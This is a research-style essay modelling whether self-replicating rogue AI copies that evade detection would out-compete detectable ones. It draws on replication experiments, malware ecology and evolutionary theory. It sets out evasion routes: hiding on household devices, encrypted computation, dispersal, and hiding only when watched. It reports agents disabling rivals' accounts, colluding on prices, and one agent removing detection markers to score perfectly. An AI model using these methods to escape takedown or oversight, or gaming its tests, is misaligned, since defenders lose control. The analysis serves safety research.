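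The test closest to replication used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers planted a worm on one of them and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself over and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model completed all the steps. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, based on how fast such models have been improving.

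The researchers made the break-in step easy by using target machines that accepted connections without a password. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the open access meant the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also lists the objection that the model controlling the process ran somewhere else.

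These are good objections to the claim that household replicators are imminent. They cast less doubt on the measurements of what the hardware can do, which matter most here. But if the controlling model, which planned each step, ran on a fast machine elsewhere, the test left out much of the disadvantage of running on a slow one.

Hiding this way seems to leave a copy with little computing power. Saxton reports that the 15 boxes ran at 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a piece of text usually shorter than a word. That is about 34,000 tokens a day for a single running model, which an agent could easily use up reading error messages and trying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports a comparison with Kimwolf, a network of over two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. All of Kimwolf would have had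 about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or one chip for about every 50,000 devices.

But c measures lost copies, and copying slows by far less than a factor of 50,000. Zhou and Freeman expect each copy to take a day or more, and the number of infected devices to double every few days. If "a few" means three to five, Guan and colleagues' worm, which doubled every 1.2 to 1.6 days, grew about two to four times as fast. This would put c roughly between a half and three quarters.

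This range is very rough because it compares a forecast for one kind of replicator with an experiment on another, and both assume easy targets. It is still probably the nearest thing to an estimate of c for a whole way of operating. It implies that running on unwatched devices would have to prevent well over half of takedowns before this variant could displace a detectable one in a crowded population, because the benefit of evasion has to exceed c.

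### Small models lose ability as well as speed

A replicator on poor hardware can run faster by using a smaller model. Saxton tried this on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that runs his home's lights. He installed a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, compressed to 768 megabytes. It generated about 13 tokens per second, more than 30 times as fast as the large model on the TV boxes, while the board kept running the lights.

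The model passed six of eight checks. It followed simple rules and could produce a correct command for the kitchen light. But Saxton had given it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else, and when he asked for the garage light, which wasn't on the list, it produced a command to switch the light on. He also had a version with 4 billion parameters ready, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the board had 3 free.

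This was one evening's test on one board and did not involve replication, but it shows the trade-off clearly. A model that runs fast on such a device may not be able to carry out a long task, and a model that can may crowd out the device's own work, which is likely to attract the owner's attention.

Lower ability slows copying, because failed attempts take time too. If attempts take equally long and the share that succeed falls from 80% to 40%, the copying rate halves. Smaller models aren't always worse at copying themselves, though. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B did so more reliably than the much larger but older Qwen3.5-122B.

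Some of this cost may also disappear with practice. Nolan reports that when small models in the Anthropic study left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. At 84%, a copy would need about 1.2 attempts per success instead of 2.2, so most of the extra attempts would happen once in the lineage instead of being repeated by every copy.

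### Moving the weights

The file transfer is probably the most conspicuous part of copying a large model. Hintze (2026) writes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a current large model would be easy to detect if it tried to spread covertly, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Watkins, one of the experts in Live Science's article, makes the same point by contrasting large models with ordinary worms, which are tiny. He considers it infeasible at present for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

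Small models avoid much of this. Over a 20-megabit-per-second connection, the larger Qwen model's 119 gigabytes would take 13 hours to move, and Saxton's 768-megabyte file would take 5 minutes. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to the same 4 bits per parameter, would be at least 4.5 gigabytes and take at least half an hour. Air and colleagues note that their smaller models, with around 30 billion parameters, fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, so a copy wouldn't be limited to data centres and TV boxes.

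Even a shorter transfer could be noticed. Stanciuc reports that a replicator on household devices would send large files between machines that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. A hundred gigabytes may look normal in a data centre, where people are paid to watch the machines, but a few gigabytes may look strange coming from a television box. Moving to poor hardware therefore lowers the chance that someone is watching but makes the copying more unusual, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

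A replicator might avoid moving its weights by teaching a fresh model instead. Hintze, who was studying evolution rather than hiding, compares this with other ways a language model might reproduce. Copying the weights takes no more than copying a file. Teaching takes billions of tokens and days of GPU time, even with Qwen3-0.6B, the model he tested and one of the smallest available, and the child acquires only part of the parent's knowledge. If teaching takes two days and copying the file takes an hour, avoiding the file would mean a c of about 0.98, before counting the lost ability.

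*Personality self replicators*, an Alignment Forum post, considers AI agents whose "personality" might spread without the weights. Such an agent would have little to move, so the cost per copy could be close to zero, but it would still need a model to run on. If it used a commercial model, the provider could monitor its requests and cut it off. Guan and colleagues chose a locally run model for their worm to avoid this dependence. The small transfer lowers c, but dependence on a provider may also lower the evasion benefit.

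### Disguised and encrypted computation

Changing what a program looks like to a scanner takes very little work. It is done once for the whole lineage or once per copy, and it doesn't slow the model while it runs, so c should be close to zero for this kind of disguise. But it doesn't hide a busy graphics processor or a large data transfer, which defenders can notice without recognising the program.

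Encrypting the computation itself is a stronger measure, and how much it slows the AI depends on the method. Trusted execution uses special hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the machine's operator can't read it. Companies use it to process confidential data on rented computers, and it usually slows a language model only slightly. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This doesn't require trusting the hardware, but it slows a language model by orders of magnitude.

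The formula for costs per unit of work gives a rough idea of what these slowdowns would do to a replicator. If, for illustration, trusted execution slowed computation by 5%, c would be at most about 0.05, and less if the replicator spent much of its time waiting for transfers or looking for hosts. With a thousandfold slowdown from homomorphic encryption, c would be 0.91 even if computation made up only 1% of the time needed to make a copy before the slowdown.

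Trusted execution could hinder a replicator more than its effect on speed suggests. It requires particular chips, and the owner of a machine normally decides whether to enable it. A replicator that ran only on such machines would have fewer hosts to choose from and would spend longer finding one for each copy. Measurements of a model's speed don't include that search time.

Both methods conceal what a computer is calculating but not that it is calculating. The machine still uses power and processor time, and homomorphic encryption makes it use far more. A copy that slowed itself a thousandfold to keep its contents secret might be easier to notice than one that didn't hide them, in which case the slowdown would not help it evade detection.

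### Spreading one copy over many machines

The 15 TV boxes are also an example of dispersal, because no single box held the whole model. Each did a small part of the work, and having to pass results between boxes added time to every token. The boxes were also slow themselves, so we can't tell from the speed of 0.39 tokens per second how much of the slowdown came from dispersal alone.

Dispersal can also shorten a copy's life, which c does not account for. If a copy needs all 15 machines, losing any one of them stops it. With a turnover of 5% per machine per day, a copy on one machine lasts 20 days on average, but a copy on 15 machines lasts about 32 hours. At the example's rate of one new copy every 69 hours, such a variant would die out even if defenders did nothing.

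Takedown works the same way. If defenders find machines independently of one another, a copy on 15 machines is safer than a copy on one only if each of the 15 is less than a fifteenth as likely to be found as the single machine. To prevent four-fifths of takedowns, as in the example, each would have to be one seventy-fifth as likely to be found.

A replicator could keep spare machines or replace lost ones quickly, but that takes more hosts and more work. Guan and colleagues' worm used a less fragile design. Copies on devices without a GPU sent their reasoning work to copies on machines with one, and if a GPU machine failed, others took over its load. Losing a small device therefore did the worm little harm, but the small devices still depended on GPU machines, which are the kind people watch.

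Extra losses like these can matter much more than slow copying, because crowding reduces the disadvantage of copying slowly but doesn't make up for lost machines. If hiding doubled the evasive variant's turnover in the example, from 0.05 to 0.10 per day, the break-even takedown rate would rise from 0.017 to 0.10 per day. For slower copying alone to have the same effect, c would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.53.

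### Rough estimates

The table gives likely values of c for a replicator that uses one kind of evasion throughout. None of them was measured directly.

| Kind of evasion | What the copy gives up | Likely evasion cost (c) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing less | Attempts to copy, and income if it pays for machines | About equal to the cut in attempts | Reasoning, with indirect support from the worm experiment |
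| Poor hardware | Speed and ability | About 0.5 to 0.75 | Weak: a forecast set against an experiment on different machines |
| Changed appearance | A little work per copy or per lineage | Close to 0 | Reasoning only |
| Trusted execution | Some speed and many possible hosts | A few hundredths, or more if suitable hosts are rare | Weak: arithmetic from an assumed 5% slowdown |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nearly all speed | Above 0.9 | Weak: arithmetic from an assumed thousandfold slowdown |
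| Dispersal | Speed, and survival when a machine is lost | Unknown, probably large, with extra losses on top | One demonstration on 15 devices, plus arithmetic |

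## Whether hidden and detectable copies compete for the same resources

If evading detection takes a lot of resources, it slows the spread of hidden copies but doesn't stop it. Detectable copies can hold hidden ones back only by using up a scarce resource that both need. Most of the evidence on whether this would happen comes from ordinary malware, whose operators have fought over the same machines for years.

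### What copies could run short of

Hidden and detectable copies are most likely to compete for machines they can break into. Whether two copies can share a machine depends on how much of it each uses. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* describes a test in which a cryptocurrency-mining program raised a cloud server's processor load from an average of 13% to 100%, leaving no spare capacity for a second miner. A copy that runs its own language model would also leave little room for another, because the model takes up much of the machine's memory as well as its processing power. A copy that relies on a model running elsewhere, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on small devices, needs much less and might fit alongside others.

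Poorly protected machines aren't rare, but many attackers are looking for them. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that attackers still widely exploit devices with default passwords. For *Container Orchestration Honeypot* (2023), Spahn, Hanke and colleagues scanned the internet for servers whose management software was open to strangers and confirmed a little over 20,000. They also put decoy servers of the same kind online, and the first attackers arrived within minutes. This suggests that exposed servers don't stay unclaimed for long. Exposed servers with GPUs good enough to run a large model must be scarcer.

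Two customers also can't both use all of the same rented computer, but a copy that finds one taken can rent another. Detectable copies would hinder evasive ones only by raising the price or using up the supply, which would take a very large number of copies.

Whether copies compete for illicit income depends on its source. A company that has just paid one extortionist may have less money to pay the next. Cryptocurrency miners share rewards in proportion to their computing power, so each new miner takes a tiny amount from every other miner, including legal ones. A miner can also keep earning after being banned from a mining pool, a service that combines miners' work. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) describes a criminal campaign that moved to another pool after a ban.

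Stolen passwords are different because two copies can log in with the same one until somebody, possibly another intruder, changes it. CyberCloud's *attackers are stealing your cpu* reports an attack on decoy servers in which the intruder shut down competing miners and then changed the administrator's password to a random string.

### Same machines, separate machines and plenty of machines

The table uses the two-variant model to show how much it matters whether hidden and detectable copies compete. It takes the earlier example (c = 0.2, e = 0.8) with a takedown rate of 0.07 per day, and gives the time a few evasive copies would take to double, first with the detectable copies present and then with all of them gone.

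| Situation | Doubling time with detectable copies | Doubling time without them |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same hosts, and detectable copies have filled them | 22 days | 3.2 days |
| Each uses its own hosts | 3.2 days | 3.2 days |
| Both use the same hosts, but 99% are free | 3.3 days | 3.2 days |

Detectable copies do much to hold back evasive ones only when both use the same hosts and those hosts are full. A surplus of free hosts might not last, because at these rates detectable copies would go from 1% of hosts to half of them in a little over three weeks.

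Separate hosts are a more lasting problem for the argument. Even a little of this separation, which biologists call niche separation, can protect the evasive variant. Suppose defenders do nothing, so that hiding is only a disadvantage, and detectable copies can reach some but not all of the hosts that evasive copies use. In the example, the evasive variant survives unless detectable copies can reach about 96% of its hosts. If hiding halves its copying rate, the threshold is still 83%.

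The previous section estimated a high c, perhaps 0.5 to 0.75, for copies living on unwatched household devices. Detectable copies could exploit that disadvantage only if they moved onto household devices too, because a copy on a television box isn't using the data-centre GPUs that faster copies need. By contrast, a variant that stays on the same servers but copies itself less often can lose those servers to faster competitors.

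Nobody has measured how much two variants of a replicator would overlap in the resources they use. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives very indirect evidence. In it, 45 coordinating agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and found 266. Agents running the same model, but working independently in places the researchers had assigned, found 21 in a shorter search. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common. So even when copies have identical weights, how they organise their search affects which flaws they find, and probably which machines they could get into.

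Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a project the same name. Two variants of one replicator might therefore target the same machines more often than two unrelated pieces of malware would.

### Malware that evicts its rivals

Mirai was a worm that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016, mostly by trying common passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

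After Mirai's source code became public in September 2016, other people launched their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. On a newly infected device, Mirai shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, and closed the service it had used to get in. Restarting the device removed the infection, so devices kept becoming available again.

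Two of the study's findings suggest that the versions were short of vulnerable devices. In late November, some versions began to exploit a flaw in another type of router, and the total number of infected devices rose to 600,000 before falling back as providers repaired the routers. Such a rise would be expected if a shortage of vulnerable devices had been limiting the population. The original network also lost its lead to two newer ones in mid-October, judging by a rough measure, how often infected devices at one American internet provider looked up each network's servers. The original could also have declined for other reasons.

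Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* reports data from 7,500 decoy devices indicating that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators hadn't kept starting new infections. The strains may have been unable to sustain themselves because rivals held most of the devices, which would mean competition was intense. Another possibility is that devices were restarting faster than the worm could reinfect them, in which case a strain might have gained little from the removal of its rivals.

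Mining malware also competes for machines. Spahn and colleagues recorded 191 attacks on their decoys in 94 days, most of them attempts to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The scripts behind the largest group of attacks removed competing miners. Trend Micro shows one cloud server going back and forth between two criminal groups within a day.

In the two-variant model, a copy keeps its host until takedown or turnover removes it. Competition would be stronger if copies could also evict each other. In the example with a takedown rate of 0.07, detectable copies occupy about two-thirds of the hosts, and each host receives 0.23 copying attempts from them per day. If one in seven of the attempts on hosts held by evasive copies evicted the evasive copy, a small evasive population would stop growing, even though takedown favours it. But eviction could equally favour the evasive variant. A copy that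 defenders struggle to find may also be hard for rivals to find, so it could evict others and rarely be evicted itself.

A hidden copy might also go unnoticed and share the machine. *Consumer routers targeted by multiple botnets*, from the Dutch government's NCSC-NL, describes a home router running two kinds of malware at once, with traces of a third. File dates suggested that one had arrived several months after the other. Trend Micro's *Router Roulette* (2024) found three groups using some of the same routers, one of them noticeably more discreet than the main criminal operation. The malware on these routers was largely passing on other people's internet traffic, which takes little computing power. The routers are therefore a good guide to copies that use a model running elsewhere, while mining is probably a better guide to copies that carry their own model.

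### AI agents that shut one another down

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents came up with the idea of evicting their rivals themselves, whereas malware does it because a programmer wrote it to. Three instances of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine and the task of rewriting the same piece of software on a shared fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

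Agents on every model quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out and then relented.

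The experiment is good evidence that agents with the same weights won't necessarily cooperate, and that they can decide to evict others without being told to attack anyone. It's weaker evidence about replicators. The agents fought over a program that could be in only one language at a time, and each had its own machine to work from, so they weren't competing for somewhere to run. They didn't need to copy themselves to survive, and no defenders were removing them. A replicator that met a rival on one server could often try another.

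### Copies that cooperate, and copies that act as decoys

The three agents clashed because their tasks conflicted. Copies of one replicator might all have the same goal, in which case a detectable copy would have little reason to evict a hidden one. It might even help the hidden copy by passing on a password or the location of a vulnerable machine. Claude agents can cooperate at other people's expense. When Anthropic had three to eight of them set prices in a simulated market and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices to the penny even when they had no direct way to communicate.

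But cooperation between copies wouldn't increase the number of machines available. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a job scheduling system and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Copies with a common goal could crowd one another out in the same way without meaning to. Cooperation would keep them from evicting one another, but it would prevent crowding only if they also agreed on how to divide the machines.

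Detectable copies could also help hidden ones by distracting defenders, if defenders can investigate only so many cases a day. *Router Roulette* describes a similar case. From 2022, Pawn Storm, a state-backed espionage group, used a criminal network of hijacked routers, where its traffic mixed with spam, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary fraud.

The model gives a rough estimate of how large this benefit might be. Suppose conspicuous copies absorb all of the defenders' attention, so that evasive copies suffer no takedowns. Suppose also that without the conspicuous copies, defenders would become good enough at finding evasive ones to remove them at the full 0.07 per day. On full, shared hosts, removing the conspicuous copies would still help the evasive ones, cutting their doubling time from 15 days to 4.3. With separate or plentiful hosts, it would hurt them, lengthening their doubling time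 from 3 days to 4.3. So if the variants don't compete, the decoy effect is a reason to take down the conspicuous copies faster.

Detectable malware can also put hidden malware at risk by drawing attention. Trend Micro found the discreet malware while investigating the criminal network on the same routers. The Dutch investigators visited their router because people had reported suspicious login attempts from such devices, and they found both infections. When the FBI disrupted the criminal network in January 2024, Pawn Storm lost a good part of its infrastructure, though it kept access to many other devices. A conspicuous outbreak may also prompt a repair that shuts out all intruders, as happened with the routers that Mirai attacked in November 2016. Ecologists call a related effect apparent competition, in which one species harms another by attracting or feeding a shared enemy. This effect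 could hold evasive copies back even if they never share a machine with detectable ones.

### Competition from AI systems that people run

Rogue copies may compete less with one another than with AI systems that people run openly. Companies can buy the best hardware and sell their services legally, while rogue copies have to find computing power and money without attracting attention. One argument against worrying much about rogue AI is that this disadvantage would make it fall steadily further behind. The usual replies are that it could steal computing power or better models, and that it could catch up if companies agreed to slow down.

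The argument applies to the two variants most clearly when they run on rented machines. Suppose human-run AI keeps 80% of the suitable machines busy, and rogue copies are so few that they hardly affect one another. With only a fifth of the machines free, fast copying gives much less advantage, so the evasive variant gains on the detectable one at takedown rates above 0.018 per day instead of 0.0875. But taking down the detectable copies would free very few machines, and human customers would probably rent most of those. Evasive copies would then become a larger share of the rogue population without becoming noticeably more numerous.

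Rogue copies would be much easier to eliminate if they had to compete with human-run AI for machines. In the example, the takedown rate above which the evasive variant dies out falls from 1.15 per day when it has all the machines to itself to 0.03 per day when human-run AI holds four-fifths of them. Both rates are based on the assumption that rogue copies can't outbid other customers, but a copy paying with stolen money might be willing to pay more than a legitimate business would.

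Legitimate AI companies don't run their models on hijacked devices such as other people's television boxes, but they compete with rogue copies there by finding security flaws first. Anthropic already uses many agents in parallel to scan open-source software for flaws. Repairing a flaw shuts out both hidden and detectable copies, whereas removing a detectable copy from a machine that is still vulnerable lets either kind take its place.

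## How evasion is inherited, and whether its cost lasts

The two-variant model treats hiding as a fixed trait with a fixed cost. That may be reasonable for bacteria over a few days, but it's a less natural assumption for AI agents, which could read about a way of hiding and use it the same day. If detectable copies can become evasive, or evasive copies can find less costly ways to hide, competition may not hold evasion back for long.

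### Selection and redesign

Takedowns could make a population stealthier by removing the copies that hide badly. They could also give the surviving copies, or people who maintain them, a reason to change. Only the removal counts as selection in the biologist's sense. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates the two effects with the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory:

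change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Let z be 1 for an evasive copy and 0 for a detectable one, so that the average of z is the evasive share of the population. For each copy, f is the number of copies it leaves after a day, counting itself if it survives, and z′ is the average z of those copies. The population's average of f is f̄. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures how much copies differ from their parents, with each parent weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

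In the opening example, when defenders remove a tenth of A's copies each day, A grows by 10% a day and B by 14%. If B makes up 10% of the population, selection raises its share by 0.33 percentage points in a day, to 10.33%. If 1 in 100 of the A copies also learns B's way of hiding that day, B's share rises by another 0.9 percentage points, nearly three times as much as selection adds.

The standard conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance, and a difference in how many copies each variant leaves. Takedowns can supply the third, but variation and inheritance depend on what a replicator copies. Whether "selection" is the right word therefore depends on how copies come to differ.

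### What a copy passes on

When a replicator copies its weights unchanged, selection has little variation to act on. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, place most computer viruses in a similar category because some spread more than others but they have no source of variation. They cite a mutation rate for complex cells of at most about one error per 10 billion base pairs per generation. At that error rate per bit, each copy of the larger Qwen model's 119 gigabytes would have about 95 wrong bits out of nearly a trillion, and ordinary file-transfer software would catch them.

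Copies with identical weights can still behave differently because of their prompts, their machines or chance. But they don't necessarily pass these differences, such as the improvised installations in the Palisade experiment, on to their own copies.

In Anthropic's study of household devices, written notes helped later copies. Copies could pass on notes about what attracts attention in the same way, with no change to the weights.

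If someone retrains the model, the new weights can carry a habit of hiding, which every copy of the file will inherit. Variation then comes mostly from deliberate changes, which can be large. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Without further assumptions, such a population needn't get better at reproducing, and its fitness can even fall towards zero. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. By analogy, a replicator that kept redesigning itself could lose a good way of hiding as easily as it found one, unless some of its copies reproduced by copying the file unchanged, which looks easy for them to do.

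The agents in *Personality self replicators*, which spread without copying any weights, can vary much more easily. They run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work as a long-running agent. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in about 50 kilobytes of text files, which describe things like its personality. In the post's example, a user, Alice, tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw rents a server with her account, downloads OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts a second instance.

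A mutation in such an agent can be as simple as a line the model adds to its files or history. According to the post, these agents would likely change freely and still function, and would split and combine, so their lineages would have no sharp boundaries. Such agents seem to meet the requirements for selection better than replicators with fixed weights do.

But copying text exactly doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the agents can switch between models, and a line that makes one model cautious might have little effect on another. *Persona self replication experiment*, a 2026 post about a laboratory test of a related idea, argues that current models could copy a persona "with reasonable fidelity". Nobody seems to have measured whether a tendency to hide survives many rounds of this copying.

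These agents may also be hard to notice even when they don't try to hide. *Personality self replicators* points out that one of them looks much like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. If they are already inconspicuous, hiding may take little extra effort, and c could be small from the start.

A model that otherwise passes on only its weights may therefore be able to evolve once it has files to edit. This fits a suggestion by Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that risk assessments should cover whether the whole agent system can evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive its model is.

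### Whether AI evolution is more like breeding

People disagree about how far natural selection explains AI systems in general. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet the conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will hold for AI systems far more capable than people, so he expects competition to favour selfish ones.

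Boudry and Friederich reply that the same conditions hold for dogs. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which models to build and release. The models' traits therefore depend on what the breeders want, and the models could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

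Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, think this comparison is too reassuring. In an April 2026 PNAS paper on "evolvable AI", they distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Their main objection, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect control, such as the taste of their milk, but developers will breed AI for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". They also argue that anyone can copy and modify open models, and that some users will select for traits that developers tried to remove, such as the ability to get past filters.

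Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, like the countless farmers who produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without a central plan. If a criminal bred an AI system for crime, the harm would come from the criminal's intentions, much as harm from cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive.

One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the more successful ones produce further versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine success. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the underlying problem. This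 is awkward for both views, because people controlled reproduction and their test still rewarded an agent for disabling a detector.

Boudry published a shorter version of the argument in PNAS in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that evaluators of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite the Palisade experiment as evidence that the ingredients for uncontrolled evolution are arriving. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. Boudry adds that deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver's future copies to depend on deceiving, and that a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on it.

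That is a fair point about a chatbot, but for a replicator facing takedown, the number of copies it leaves does depend on whether defenders notice it. Boudry and Friederich would say such a replicator has "gone feral", and they agree that feral AI could be very dangerous. The two sides hardly differ on what takedown would do. Müller and his co-authors write that control "unless 100% efficient" will select for ways around it, and Boudry also expects attempts at eradication to favour evasion. They disagree about how close this situation is and how badly it would end. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

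Both sides also expect AI to be able to plan some of its own evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that feral AI systems might choose their own improvements, in which case their evolution wouldn't be blind. The other side expects AI to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. This kind of foresight is a bigger problem for the cost argument than whether to call the process selection.

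### Detectable copies can learn to hide

In the two-variant model, the detectable variant disappears only if defenders remove it or evasive copies crowd it out. But detectable copies might also adopt the evasive variant's way of hiding. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between members of the same generation. It is common in bacteria, and Boudry and Friederich expect it to be so common among AI systems that natural selection will explain less about them.

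Even slow learning can outweigh a substantial evasion cost. In the example with a cost of 0.2 and a turnover of 5% a day, suppose evasive copies fill the hosts and defenders do nothing. A small number of detectable copies would then grow by cm / (1 − c), or 1.25% a day. If each of them also has more than a 1.25% chance per day of adopting the evasive trait, the detectable variant dies out even though it copies itself faster.

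Lo and Zhao's model suggests how much time learning could save. In the model, a population's environment suddenly changes, so that only 1 individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way. If the others can't change, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it lost. If they can learn and pass on what they learn, it takes about 22. If they can also test one new variant of themselves in each generation, it takes about 6. If a generation lasts 69 hours, the time per copy in the example, recovery takes almost 14 months without learning and 18 days with both learning and testing. These figures depend on invented learning rates, but learning generally speeds recovery because poorly adapted individuals can improve instead of being replaced. They can improve even if no individual has the best behaviour at the start.

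This weakens the case for leaving detectable copies alone, because each of them might invent a way to hide. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of doing so, the first success would take about 100 days on average in a population of 100, while a population of 10,000 would have about one a day. Viossat and Noble's proof that containment delays resistant tumours leaves out new mutations after treatment starts, and that simplification is much riskier for rogue AI.

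Sharing has limits, though. Copies with conflicting goals might not help one another, and exchanging information creates traffic that defenders could notice. If copies hid in the same way, defenders could also use what they learned from one caught copy to find others.

### Hiding only when someone is watching

An agent that could tell when defenders were looking might hide only then and otherwise behave like a detectable copy. Digital organisms, which have no foresight, evolved in one experiment to recognise when researchers were testing them. If hiding has a cost of 0.2 and a replicator hides 10% of the time, its average cost is 0.02. If its timing is good enough to keep the full evasion benefit of 0.8, the break-even takedown rate in a crowded population falls from 0.017 to 0.0013 per day. Selection then favours evasion even if defenders take more than two years, on average, to remove a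 detectable copy.

All of this gain comes from timing. If the replicator hid at random 10% of the time, and defenders were equally likely to find it at any moment, its evasion benefit would also fall by nine-tenths, to 0.08, and the break-even rate, cm / (e − c), would not change.

| When the copy hides | Average cost (c) | Benefit (e) | Break-even rate in a crowded population |
|---|---|---|---|
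| Always | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.017 per day |
| 10% of the time, at random | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.017 per day |
| 10% of the time, perfectly timed | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.0013 per day |
| The same, with a further 3% cost for keeping watch | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0033 per day |

The last row includes the work of checking whether anyone is watching, and conditional hiding still lowers the break-even rate by four-fifths. But perfect timing is a strong assumption, because some monitoring leaves no sign that a copy could notice, and records of network traffic let defenders look back at what a copy did when it thought nobody was watching. If defenders watch all the time, the copy has to hide constantly, and the cost returns to 0.2.

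### Removing the cost and keeping the benefit

In bacteria, the cost of a trait can disappear without anyone planning it. In *Adaptation to the Fitness Costs of Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (1997), Schrag, Perrot and Levin studied mutations that make bacteria resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. Without the drug, one such mutation put the bacteria at a disadvantage of 14% per generation, and another 18%. The bacteria then acquired further mutations elsewhere that made up for the disadvantage, and they stayed resistant. Biologists call this *compensation*.

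The researchers then put the drug-sensitive version of the gene into the compensated bacteria. These sensitive bacteria did 4% to 30% worse per generation than the adapted resistant ones. The compensating mutations had made a return to sensitivity harmful, so removing the drug would no longer bring sensitive bacteria back.

If something similar happened to replicators, pausing takedowns wouldn't bring detectable copies back either. This is only an analogy, but compensation could be faster in software, because an engineer, human or AI, can look for the step that wastes time and rewrite it, while bacteria have to wait for a lucky mutation. The engineer needn't intend to help a rogue AI. Someone who speeds up encrypted computation for hospitals could speed it up for evasive copies too.

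General progress doesn't necessarily lower c, though, because c compares the two variants. If a better model doubles the copying speed of both, c stays the same. Only improvements that help evasive copies more will lower it. Better engineering may also fail to remove some costs. If a copy avoids attention by making half as many attempts to spread, more efficient code won't restore the missing attempts.

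Even a partial fall in the cost of evasion can matter a lot. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that people still evaluate and can penalise by reducing the number of copies they make. Genuinely helping people reduces a system's copies by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that don't pretend or escape. With these invented numbers, genuine help wins if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of copies. Openly selfish systems win under weaker penalties, while stronger penalties favour pretence because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never catch the pretenders.

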